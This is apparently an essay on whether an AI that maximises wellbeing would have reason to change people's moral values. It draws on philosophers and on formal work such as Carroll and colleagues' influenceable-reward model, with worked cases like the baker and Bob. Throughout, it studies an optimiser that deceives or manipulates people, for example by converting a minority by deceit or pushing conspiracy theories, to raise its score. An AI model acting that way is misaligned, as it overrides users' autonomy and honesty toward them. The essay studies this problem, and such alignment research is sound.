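A natural response is that new desires shouldn't outweigh existing ones merely because somebody has created them. The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends a version of this with the case of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or take a pill that will make her permanently prefer life as a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way but thinks taking the pill would be a mistake, because an act can't supply its own justification. Flying planes would satisfy Faith's preferences only if she took the pill, so this satisfaction can't be a reason to take it.

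Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, disagrees, and replaces the pill with a bit more thought. Faith now prefers to be an astronaut, but would prefer to stay a pilot if she thought about it a little longer. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that she should stop thinking, which would be odd advice. Heathwood's cleaner example is a man choosing between white and gray paint for his house. He prefers white now and would prefer gray if he went on thinking, but he will always be happy with whichever he picks, and it makes no difference which he does. Heathwood concludes that changing our desires to fit the world can be just as prudent as changing the world to fit our desires, and suspects that much of the resistance to this idea comes from a dislike of mind-altering pills.

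This is probably the best argument for the optimiser, because the thought experiment rules out brain-altering pills and allows conversation. An adviser who got Faith to think for longer would not have wronged her. But the man with the paint chooses for himself, about something he has never much cared about, and only his own satisfaction is at stake. Moral values are different in all three respects. A landlady who thinks it wrong to evict tenants in winter doesn't object for the sake of her own contentment, so she would not be reassured to hear that she will be just as content once she has stopped minding.

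A system that measures wellbeing by an objective list of goods has no incentive to make people want less. If health is on the list, widows in poor health are badly off even if they don't complain, and the system has to find them a doctor. But it also has a reason to press the listed goods on people who don't care for them. It might coax a hermit who is happy alone into wanting friends, because he will be much easier to provide with friends once he wants them.

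Someone also has to write the list of goods. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that a large share of the people who develop AI lean towards utilitarianism and that their moral views are far from representative of the public's. The piece is a polemic for a rival theory, and its evidence is mostly personal ties among prominent people and one researcher's estimates. It also accuses these developers of wanting to maximise pleasure rather than a list of goods. But its complaint about representation doesn't depend on their being utilitarians, because any small group that drafted a list for everyone would leave out things that other people live for.

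Nussbaum's own list is less open to this objection, because it consists mainly of things that people should be able to do, such as vote, play or practise a religion, and leaves the choice to them. A system that used her list would make sure that the hermit could have friends, but wouldn't push him to make any. However, it would no longer be maximising how well people's lives actually go, because it would have to accept that some people will use their opportunities badly.

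### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner wanted a person's wellbeing to depend on their own view of their life, without implying that every contented slave is well off. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) he argued that wellbeing is authentic happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life that is informed and autonomous. Satisfaction is informed if learning the facts about one's life would not change it, and autonomous if it reflects one's own standards and those standards were not acquired through indoctrination or similar conditioning.

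This looks like what the optimiser needs. If the system converted the ten by flattering them and hiding facts, their later happiness would not be authentic. Their 50 units would not count, and conversion would score −2 instead of 48. Arneson's pill would presumably fail for the same reason, at least if he took it unknowingly. The widows' contentment would not count either, insofar as it rests on a lifetime of being taught to expect nothing.

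It is hard to say which influences destroy autonomy. Everyone gets their first standards from people they didn't choose. If this disqualified their happiness from counting as wellbeing, hardly anybody would ever have been well off. But if ordinary upbringing is acceptable, a system that runs good schools can shape the next generation's values and count the resulting happiness in full.

We also can't tell whether a desire was imposed just by knowing that it came from conditioning. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes a man called Hansel who is easily distracted at work and wishes he weren't. He puts himself through conditioning until he wants to work, and most people would say that the new desire is his own. This seems to be because Hansel chose the change. But a system with influence over his choices could first persuade him to want the conditioning, and we would then need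 a second test to judge whether that persuasion imposed the want on him.

Sumner's requirement can even give an optimiser more reason to interfere. A woman raised in a strict religious community to want nothing but keeping house may be happy doing it, yet on his theory her happiness may count for little or nothing. An optimiser that measured only authentic happiness would therefore lose very little by unsettling her, and could gain a good deal if she ended up happy on her own terms. Some people would call that liberation, but she might well have refused it beforehand, in which case it would also be an imposition.

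Even if philosophers agreed on a perfect definition of autonomy, another gap would remain. Sumner's theory defines which happiness counts as a benefit to the person who has it, but it doesn't forbid manipulating people for the benefit of others. Suppose the ninety can't be persuaded, a constitution rules out suppression, and the ninety's distress is fully informed and their own. Strict tolerance scores −40. Converting the ten by deceit scores −2 because it relieves the ninety, even though the ten's new happiness counts for nothing. The optimiser would therefore deceive the ten. To prevent that, the designers would have to forbid the deceit however much it added to the total, and the system would then no longer be simply maximising wellbeing.

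## The case for leaving changes of value to people themselves

Some people would go further than a ban on deceit and forbid the system to choose a direction for anyone's moral values. It could still treat the widows and build houses by the sea, but people would work out right and wrong for themselves. The system would have to act on some set of values in the meantime, and supporters of this position disagree about which.

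### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of superintelligent AI, proposed in 2004 that such a system should act on people's extrapolated volition. This means what they would want if they knew more, had heard more arguments, had reflected longer and understood themselves better. The system's guess would be like that of a man whose friend asks for orange juice when the fridge contains only lemonade. He brings lemonade, guessing that his friend would want it if he could see inside the fridge. Similarly, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what feuds do to a society. The system would act on the wish he would have after that talk, even if the talk never happens.

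Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition for humanity as a whole, in which the system extrapolates everyone's wishes and acts where the results agree. Supporters often argue that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence with their own values, it might still be promoting glorious deaths in battle. Today's programmers probably hold some views that will look just as bad one day, and they can't tell which ones.

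Extrapolation also removes the incentive to convert people, because on this view what is right depends on where reflection would lead from the minds people have now. A pill that made someone want to murder children would not make murder right, so the system would gain nothing by handing it out. In the invented town, it would gain nothing by converting the ten unless they would want that on reflection, starting from their present views. Wei Dai's repair also removed this incentive, by counting only present preferences, but it counted the ninety's disapproval as it stood, whereas extrapolation counts it only if it would survive more facts and more thought.

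The designers would still have to say which changes of mind count as reflection. A good argument changes people's minds, but so would a flickering pattern on a screen that exploited a flaw in the brain. Sumner had the same difficulty separating upbringing from indoctrination.

Everyone's reflection would probably not end in the same place, either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, compares people to walkers who set out from one spot. After ten metres they are close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction has put them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement about health and wealth is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it.

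Forethought also expects many people to reject the results. A man buying his wife a birthday present might suspect that years of ethical reflection would leave him unable to justify putting her interests above a stranger's, but he would probably buy it anyway. A system that acted on extrapolated volition could therefore do things that hardly anyone alive wants. It wouldn't have changed people's values or imposed new ones, but they would have to live with the consequences of values they don't hold.

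### Letting people decide when AI joins in

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would rather rely on the reflection that people actually do. He hopes that AI will give them the time, space and safety to figure out what they want, and will keep their options open while they do it. AI may help them think, but he wants people to decide when and how. He objects to developers deploying a system because they have to stay competitive, with everyone accepting whatever it does to their values. He says that every proposal he has seen for AI to replace ordinary moral deliberation seemed really bad to him.

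A wellbeing optimiser that followed Christiano's rule would prevent famines and teach moral philosophy to anyone who asked, but it would not decide that the ninety should change their values.

But people can't make this decision individually. If half the parents in a town let an AI tutor discuss ethics with their children, the other children will hear about it in the playground. A church or a political party that uses AI to win people over will gain on rivals that wait. Christiano's rule therefore requires restraint from many organisations, which no designer can build into a single system.

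### Boundaries

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for guidance in the liberal tradition, by which he means the rules that let people with different values live alongside one another. Clippy is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it kills everyone for the raw material. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would have a similar motive for killing people, because human bodies are an inefficient way of turning matter into pleasure.

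He imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. By liberal standards this is nobody else's business. A strict utilitarian, however, could also find fault with how all their neighbours live. One neighbour, Jim, watches trashy television while drunk and would get more pleasure from Mozart, and another is a bit obsessive about collecting stamps.

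Carlsmith calls such complaints "meddling preferences", because they concern what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. They resemble Dworkin's external preferences, but Dworkin's remedy would not be enough here, because a system could ignore the ninety's disapproval and still steer Jim towards Mozart for his own good. The instruction to maximise wellbeing is itself a meddling preference, since it applies to what everyone does in their own living room.

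These boundaries don't protect everything. Nobody may torture a child, even in their own home, and Carlsmith thinks that some abuses inside a country justify other countries in crossing its borders. Crossing a boundary is often justified because someone inside it is already violating someone else's. He accepts that liberals make a value judgment of their own when they set these boundaries. For example, before they protect a man's right to do as he likes in his yard, they must decide whether the dogs he fights there have any claim against him.

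Carlsmith defends leaving other people's values alone, but he also accepts that doing so can lead to great loss. Suppose the paperclip sect prospers honestly, openly wins over the public, and ends up controlling most of the resources of the future. Nobody suffers, and everyone else keeps ample resources of their own. He thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he denies that it would be like murder or would justify the same response.

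### Living together without agreeing

Extrapolated volition depends on the hope that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, call this hope the Axiom of Rational Convergence and decline to adopt it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names. They compare the choice to geometry, where mathematicians can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and get a different but consistent system. They also argue that no amount of education, information or time will settle some disagreements, such as whether fairness means equal shares or shares according to need, effort or rank.

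On one view, societies hold together through conventions and institutions, such as traffic laws, courts and habits of compromise, which can work even when many people privately disagree with them. A woman who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because she accepts the procedure. Others obey a rule out of habit or self-interest, or because the state forces them to, as the American federal government did when it enforced school desegregation.

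Leibo and colleagues would presumably be content with strict tolerance in the invented town, although it scored worse than suppression on the full count. They could reply that the count measures the wrong thing, because a society needs to know how its members can live together, and some unhappiness about the neighbours is a normal part of that.

Their practical advice is less reassuring for the ten, because they want AI systems to fit the norms of each community, and the ninety set most of the norms in this one. Desegregation is an awkward example for them, since the federal government overruled local norms. They also allow broader principles that protect pluralism, but they regard these as products of particular political systems, so the principles help the ten only if they live under such a system.

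The paper also treats factual claims as governed by norms that vary between cultures. This makes it harder to explain why the system may correct a man who believes that immigrants spread disease. The paper still allows that better information can settle some disputes, and it would have to rely on that in the case of the town.

### Whether people reflect at all

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect a lot from human reflection. Wei Dai thinks AI researchers and moral philosophers generalise too much from themselves. They suspect they are confused about ethics and want to resolve that confusion by reasoning, but Dai doubts that many other people do.

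Dai draws on *The Status Game*, in which the journalist Will Storr describes morality as a contest for status. In his account, people adopt the beliefs their group rewards and experience them as facts. Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This is weak evidence, because most people who donate a kidney give it to someone they know. His historical examples are stronger evidence. Marie Stopes, the British birth control campaigner, defied respectable opinion on contraception, but she was also a eugenicist who wanted to stop "unfit" people from having children.

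If Dai is right, a system that leaves people alone leaves moral questions to a competition for approval rather than to open-minded reflection, and everybody may soon have an AI adviser to help them compete. Bad values could become more firmly established because the system faithfully served the people who held them.

One reader replied that philosophers also compete for status, in a group that awards it differently. The reader argued that people's real values are largely inborn and that competing for status affects only the values they pretend to have, so an AI could satisfy nearly everyone by giving each person a private utopia. Dai asked what would stop people from filling their utopias with simulated enemies to punish or low-status people to lord over. The reader would forbid simulating existing people without their consent but would tolerate invented underlings as better than extinction,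 which is a large concession for a position whose appeal lies in respect for other people.

Forethought shares some of Dai's pessimism. It suspects that most people today would dismiss the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves alien. This is an informed guess, as Forethought offers no survey to support it.

Dai does not conclude that anyone should force better values on people. Dai suggests, among other options, an AI that encourages people to reflect philosophically and helps them do it better. But many people have not asked for this, and encouraging them to question their beliefs would probably change those beliefs. The proposal needs an account of which kinds of encouragement are acceptable.

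### No untouched values to return to

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, raises a different problem. Suppose designers tell a system to serve human values, whatever those turn out to be. Values depend partly on upbringing and culture, and the system will affect both. If it gives people what they want now, changes what they want, and then gives them that too, it has followed its instructions throughout. The instructions don't specify which values it should steer people towards.

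One remedy is to tell the system not to influence values at all. Dearnaley compares this to keeping a vehicle from becoming magnetic when its driver steers by compass. He thinks it would work against crude methods, because terrifying people with hellfire or teaching them not to think does visible damage. For gentler influences, the designers would need to know what people's values would be without the system, and he finds something wrong with each candidate:

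- Values from the environment in which humans evolved. Hunter-gatherer cultures differ widely, and their members would have no views on most modern questions.
- Values from a world that never built AI. A society that had banned AI would be unusually cautious, so its values would reflect the ban.
- Values from just before superintelligent AI arrived. Plenty of records would survive, but the people in them would never have faced the choices that later technology creates.
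- Values averaged over a long period. This slows the system's influence without stopping it.

Dearnaley doesn't think extrapolation avoids the problem if it includes how people would develop together. The system would then have to predict the society they live in, including new inventions and the behaviour of other AI systems. Small errors would grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the prediction was worthless. He suggests a system might instead simulate many slightly different histories, discard the disasters, and aim for values that most of the remaining societies would rate fairly well. He admits this needs more thought. For instance, if all those societies followed the same rule, they would grow alike and their opinions would no longer be independent.

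Yudkowsky's supporters can answer part of this objection by extrapolating from people's minds as they were on a fixed date, which the system's later influence can't alter. But even imagined reflection has to happen in some order, with particular teachers and companions. If a woman would reach one conclusion by reading Mill first and another by reading Aristotle first, her present mind doesn't determine what she would want on reflection.

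### Standing back has effects too

A system that never argues with anyone about ethics can still change what they value. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, the researcher Nora Ammann gives the example of an assistant that has to predict what its user wants. Simple wants are easier to predict, so the assistant might gradually narrow a man's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries, without anyone intending it.

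One reader objected that most recommendation systems optimise only for the next click, which can make people less predictable, and that any narrowing is usually a side effect. The reader thought systems that plan many steps ahead were more dangerous, because they can learn to change people on purpose. Ammann largely agreed. A wellbeing optimiser that plans over decades would be the more dangerous kind of system.

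Trying too hard to keep values as they are leads to value lock-in. Suppose that designers write today's values into a system that resists modification, and governments then rely on it to run schools and draft laws. A later generation might never come to think differently, and if it did, it would have to overcome the system's resistance to act on its views. Nobody needs to intend this, and the designers might even believe they were protecting people from manipulation. Ammann therefore argues, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, that AI systems must avoid both causing illegitimate changes of value and preventing legitimate ones.

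*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a fixed list of values would go wrong even if everyone still endorsed every word of it, because the system's own work changes what the words mean in practice. For example, once millions of people write with AI, they have to consider whether honesty requires them to say so, a question that hardly arose before. On this argument, retraining the system on more examples of human preferences would not help if people expressed those preferences using the old concepts.

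Leaving moral change to people also favours those who can demand it. Forethought notes that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, although humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day, and digital minds couldn't either if their makers designed them never to complain. A system that waited for victims to speak up would never respond to the mistreatment of either group.

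### Tests of an acceptable change

Since every policy affects people's values, supporters of this third position need a way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Ammann gives the example of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Most people would accept what happened to Daniel, condemn what happened to Elsa, and hesitate over Finley. All three love the same music, so the difference must lie in how they came to love it. People can also acquire moral values in these three ways.

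One test is whether the person approved of the change beforehand. Daniel did, and the philosopher Agnes Callard would call him an aspirant, someone who acts on a dim sense of a value he can't yet fully appreciate. The test would also rule out converting the ten. But suppose a man who grew up despising black people takes a job and loses his prejudice after years of working beside black colleagues. He would have refused this change if offered it in advance. If an optimiser had found him the job for that purpose, the test would count the change as an imposition, though many people would be glad of it.

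People can also approve a change in their values beforehand without knowing what they are agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and, as a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. The vampires all say that they love it, but they are judging by the values they have as vampires. Paul argues that people can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and comparing them.

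In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the British philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks which values a person should use to make a decision when their values may change. Deciding whether to take an umbrella is simple because the person will care just as much about staying dry when it rains. Someone deciding whether to have a child, however, may care about different things afterwards. Pettigrew proposes, roughly, that people use a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves.

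Suppose a woman now rates life without children at 6 and parenthood at 3, but would rate parenthood at 10 if she became a parent. If we ignore her past selves and give her future self a weight of *w*, parenthood scores 3(1 − *w*) + 10*w*, or 3 + 7*w*. Life without children still scores 6, assuming her values don't change if she has none. Parenthood scores higher if *w* is above about 0.43.

This seems a sensible way to decide as long as nobody is designing her future self. If an optimiser could bring her to rate the new life at 100, her future self's rating would need a weight of only about 0.03 to justify the change. Capping ratings at 10 would limit the damage, but the optimiser could still aim for a 10 every time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that it is hard to say how much weight each self should get, and that adding up selves ignores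 what makes them one person.

Approval afterwards is a less strict test. The man who lost his prejudice passes it, and so does a girl whose parents made her share her toys and who is grateful for it at thirty. But the test fails in Elsa's case. She loves jazz, and she also approves of how she came to love it, because the cult has taught her to trust its methods. The cult could have used the same methods to teach her to hate jazz, and she would have approved of that too.

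If a cult changes someone's values, her later approval is evidence that the change was good only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. If the cult can secure her approval either way, that approval should not affect anyone's judgement of the change. Her regret would still be evidence against the change, because the cult was trying to prevent it. Asking people whether they approve can therefore catch clumsy manipulation, but it becomes less useful as a system gets better at changing people.

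Forethought describes a real case that is harder to judge. In 1890, under intense pressure from the American federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. But most grew up under the ban, so their disapproval can't show that the pressure was justified. Defending the pressure requires another argument, such as one based on how polygamy affected the wives.

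*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI can disempower its users, already uses a version of this test. Its criteria for recognising distorted value judgements in conversations exempt users who reflect on the AI's view, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the result authentically represents their own values. Requiring thought is better than requiring approval alone, but a very skilled manipulator would leave people feeling that their new values were authentically their own.

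To avoid the problem, the reader who corrected Ammann about recommendation systems suggested judging a change by the values the person would have had without the AI. For Elsa, those would be the values she would have had if she had never met the cult, which the cult could not have influenced. Researchers have formalised this idea, though it depends on the kind of baseline that Dearnaley doubts anyone can find. The reader also conceded that the rule might block good changes that people would never have made without the system.

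Openness about the influence is easier to check. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists values for an AI model and treats undisclosed nudging towards conclusions as a violation of people's capacity to form their own beliefs. Requiring disclosure would stop the school that quietly replaces two books a year, because it would have to tell parents how it planned to change the reading list. But it would not stop Elsa's cult if the brochure described the drugs. And a company could technically comply with a paragraph in its terms of service, which would do little for users who don't notice the influence when it happens.

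The same list allows influence through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and rules out emotional manipulation and exploiting biases. This tests whether people change for reasons. The woman who gives up angling after learning that fish feel pain passes the test, and *Who's in Charge?* likewise accepts changes that follow naturally from correcting a factual mistake. However, a system could turn a town against immigrants using only accurate reports of crimes by immigrants. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also calls for multiple perspectives, which would help, although someone would have to choose them. In other cases the test is too strict. The man who lost his prejudice at work may never have heard an argument against it, and if Dai is right about how people form moral views, most changes for the better would fail too.

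Ammann's own proposal comes closest to a test of reversibility. She thinks a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or reverse it while it is happening. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts, whereas the cult undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Finley could have closed the app, but the algorithm may have made that harder. One reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Parenthood is like this, and someone who learns that fish feel pain cannot choose to unlearn it.

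A right to turn back also protects only people who still want to use it, and someone who has relied on a system for years may no longer want to. Ammann accepts that her criterion would rule out some attractive changes unless people could back out of them, such as pressing a button that turned everyone against war. She would rather miss these changes because she expects worse results without the criterion.

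A designer could require a change of values to pass several tests at once. This would make it very hard for Elsa's cult to operate, but also for anyone to cure the prejudiced man. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding each AI system to standards for its social role, negotiated by the people affected. Most people expect a teacher to influence their children's values more than an accountant does, and they argue about the limits at school meetings. An optimiser that acted as teacher, accountant and newspaper at once would be much harder to fit into this arrangement.

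Even a perfect set of tests would govern how people change but not in which direction. An honest, reversible campaign to convert the ten would pass as easily as one to persuade the ninety to be more tolerant. Carlsmith may accept that, but anyone who wants the system to favour the second campaign would need a further reason.

### Facts that divide the three positions

Some of this dispute is about what people owe each other, and no experiment will settle it. A good deal of it depends on facts:

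- **Does the goal reward changing people?** The arithmetic of the town suggests that it does, but a designer might find a way to remove the reward without making the system useless. If so, the pessimists would lose their main argument, and the tests would mostly have to catch accidents.
- **Does tolerance make people better off?** The optimists need the targets of intolerance to gain from it, and their case is much stronger if the intolerant gain as well. If disapproving of other people costs almost nothing, or is even enjoyable, the system has less reason to change the ninety's minds.
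- **How far can anyone move moral views?** If adults hardly ever change theirs, an optimiser might leave them alone simply because persuasion costs too much. The main dispute would then be about children.
- **Does AI move them?** A chatbot that changed what people said for an afternoon would make little difference to any of the three positions. If people still held the new view a year later, it would matter a great deal whether they had known what the chatbot was doing.

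## What an optimiser does when it can change the preferences it serves

In the town example, the goal itself seemed to reward changing people. Computer scientists have since worked this out more generally, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a learning system. The system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action that leads to a new state, and receives a reward set by one fixed formula. It chooses actions to maximise its total reward. A fixed formula suits a chess program, since no move changes what counts as winning, but it suits a wellbeing optimiser badly because how good an outcome is for people depends partly on their values, which the system can affect.

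Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single formula with a family of formulas. Their dynamic-reward decision process has five parts:

- the states the world can be in;
- the "cognitive states" a person can be in, which cover values, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they rate what happens;
- the actions open to the system;
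- a rule that gives the chances of each next world state and each next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action;
- a reward formula for each cognitive state.

The fourth part lets the system's actions change the person. The fifth lets one event have several scores, depending on which version of the person rates it. The model doesn't specify which score the system should use, so designers have to decide.

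In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates being left alone at 10 a step and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at 100 and being left alone at −100. He returns to his old views if the system stops showing them. No course of action is best by both sets of values, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. Over three steps that totals 100, against 30 for leaving him alone, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

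In their terms, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy makes the person's values develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This covers side effects as well as deliberate persuasion, so a system can have such an incentive without having anything like a plan to change the person's mind.

### A baker and his Sundays

An invented case with smaller numbers makes it easier to compare objectives. A baker believes working on Sundays is wrong. The system, which plans over three years, can support him by finding ways to make the shop profitable on a six-day week, or convert him by persuading him that Sunday trading is fine.

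If it supports him, he keeps his belief and rates each year at 5. If it converts him, he quarrels with his congregation and has a wretched first year, which scores 0 by his old values. After that he opens on Sundays, makes more money and rates each year at 9, though by his old values each would score only 1. By his new values even the wretched year scores 9, because he is glad he went through it.

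The table shows what the system would do under each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, using their names.

| Objective | Which values score each year | What happens to the baker |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones he holds that year | Converted, 18 to 15 |
| Final reward | The ones he ends up with | Converted, 27 to 15 |
| Initial reward | The ones he started with | Supported, 15 to 2 |
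| Natural shifts reward | The ones he would have held without the system | Supported, 15 to 2, if he would have kept his belief |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones he holds that year, but the system may not alter how they develop | Conversion ruled out |
| Myopic reward | The ones he holds now, counting this year only | Supported, 5 to 0 |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice |
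| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to hold | Conversion ruled out |

### Objectives that reward influence

Real-time reward favours conversion if the system plans far enough ahead, because once he is converted, his old values count only in the first year. Over *n* years, converting scores 9(*n* − 1) and supporting scores 5*n*. Supporting therefore scores higher over two years, by 10 to 9, but converting scores higher over ten, by 81 to 50.

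If the first year is much worse, the system only has to plan further ahead before it favours conversion. If the baker suffered so badly that the first year scored −100, conversion would still score higher overall once the system planned over 28 years or more. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two sets of values and a one-way switch between them. If the average score after the switch can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch. This weakens Alerus's argument about outrage, because over a long enough plan the later gains outweigh any outrage that fades.

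Planning over shorter periods is not a reliable fix, though. It removes slow kinds of influence, but it also ignores the delayed harm from quick ones. Clickbait, for example, gets a click immediately but later makes the user stop trusting the site. A system that counts only the next click will serve it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

Final reward is even more permissive, because the baker's old values don't count at all. Even a system that planned for a single year would convert him. Final reward is appealing because people often judge their lives better in hindsight, but the system can change the values they will judge by.

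### Objectives that hold people still

Initial reward seems to remove the incentive to change the baker's values, since doing so can't change the formula that scores his life, but it still gives the system an incentive to reverse later changes. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, and later drifts back by chance to the views he held before, the system will push him into conspiracy theories again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and it resembles value lock-in on a small scale. Wei Dai's repair of counting only present preferences has much in common with initial reward and fails in a similar way.

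An optimiser can also change people's values by accident. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. A system that scores his life by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step scores −10 by the values he now has. Such a system could make someone miserable without limit to fulfil an ambition they have given up.

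The natural shifts reward allows for the ways people would change anyway. It scores the baker's life by the values he would have come to hold without the system, but Dearnaley doubts whether anyone can find that baseline. It also fails in Derek's case, because without the system he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Finally, it gives the system no credit for helping people improve on the course they were already following.

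Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence on preferences, including support for values a person already holds. If money worries would otherwise wear down the baker's belief within two years, the system is not allowed to help him keep the shop closed on Sundays, because that help would change how his values develop. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this objective permits is doing nothing.

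A myopic system ignores the future, so it is less useful, and it can still serve clickbait. Privileged reward, which in the paper includes extrapolated volition, works well if the designers pick the right values, but picking them is most of the problem. Derek's case also arises here if they pick his ambition.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. Among these policies, the system picks one that can't be changed to score better by one set of values without scoring worse by another. Suppose the baker would score 4 a year without help, or 12 in total. Conversion scores only 2 by his old values, so the rule forbids it. The system may support him only if that support also scores at least as well as no help by his possible new values.

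ParetoUD is the only one of the eight objectives that can't lead to a policy that leaves some version of the person worse off than if the system had never existed. But it often rules out everything except inaction, as it does for Bob. The rule also becomes stricter as the system becomes more persuasive, because it covers every set of values the system could bring about. If the system could turn the baker into a fanatic who wants all shops closed all week, it would have to satisfy the fanatic as well.

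### The same numbers, a different verdict

Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she is energised she does, even for future occasions when she will be tired again. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, but many people who would condemn the system that converts Bob would hesitate to condemn the one that gets Diana to exercise.

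A formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike, so it can't protect Bob and also help Diana. The baker's numbers would also fit the man from the previous section who lost his prejudice by working beside black colleagues. By his old values, his first year at work might score 0 and each later year 1, while by his new values every year would score 9. ParetoUD, or any rule that requires approval under both sets of values, would stop the system from finding him that job.

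Carroll and colleagues concede that this argument depends partly on how little information the model contains. Designers could add facts, such as whether the person was told the truth or could have walked away, but they would then be relying on philosophical tests of acceptable change. Choosing which facts to add would be a moral judgement that they couldn't derive from the mathematics.

### When measured wellbeing works like real-time reward

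The reward in this model can stand for a person's wellbeing as well as for what they want. Suppose a system asks a million people every month how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, and tries to maximise the total of their answers over fifty years. People answer by the standards they hold that month, so the system can raise the total either by improving their lives or by changing their standards. It is maximising real-time reward over a very long horizon, the combination most likely to favour conversion.

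A system that tracked people's moods would behave in much the same way wherever moods depend on values. The baker, for example, can't enjoy a busy Sunday until he stops believing that working on Sunday is a sin. But toothache hurts whatever people believe about it, so the system would have to arrange dental treatment. The incentive to change people should therefore be weakest for basic physical needs and strongest for disapproval, guilt, ambition and faith, which are close to what people mean by moral values.

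The system's incentives also depend on the timing of the measurement. If the system asked people only at the end of their lives, it would have the incentives of final reward. If the designers asked everyone about their ideals in a single year and kept those answers permanently, the system would have the incentives of initial reward. An objective list of goods works more like privileged reward, because the designers choose the standard in advance.

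A hedonist could accept converting the baker. If the units measure pleasure, 18 is better than 15, and his old objection matters only insofar as it made him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues reply that this sum assumes ratings from different versions of a person share one scale, which philosophers dispute. The assumption is most important for a system that relies on questionnaires, because a 9 from the baker who trades on Sundays and a 5 from his earlier self, who wouldn't, may not be comparable.

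Letting Bob rate becoming a conspiracy theorist lower than −100 wouldn't resolve the problem. If he truly dreaded it, he might choose a rating low enough to outweigh all the later gains, but the conspiracy theorist he would become could exaggerate just as much in the other direction, and neither rating has a natural limit.

An optimiser with this incentive still wouldn't change everyone's values. It gains only when it can give someone new values that would bring higher average scores than the best life available under the old ones, and many people's ways of life already suit them well. The paper's examples are tiny and use numbers the researchers chose, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Comparing eight objectives also doesn't rule out a better one. For now, a designer who wants to remove the reward for changing people has to accept either a system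 that holds them to old values or one that does very little.

### Limits on how far a system may move people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to avoid both outcomes. They think that influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that designers should govern it. Their target, which is close to a wellbeing optimiser's, is a person's true experienced wellbeing over time. They define this to include both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences. Nobody can observe it directly, so the system estimates it and tries to raise it within five limits.

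They add two things to the earlier model. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. They also track people's factual beliefs separately from their preferences. The limits are as follows:

- Inner coherence: the system may not create more than a set amount of conflict between the layers, as when a man takes on so much work to support his family that he never sees them.
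- Reflective endorsement: the person, looking back with the preferences they have at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: their preferences may not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: errors in the factual beliefs behind their preferences must not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what a person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

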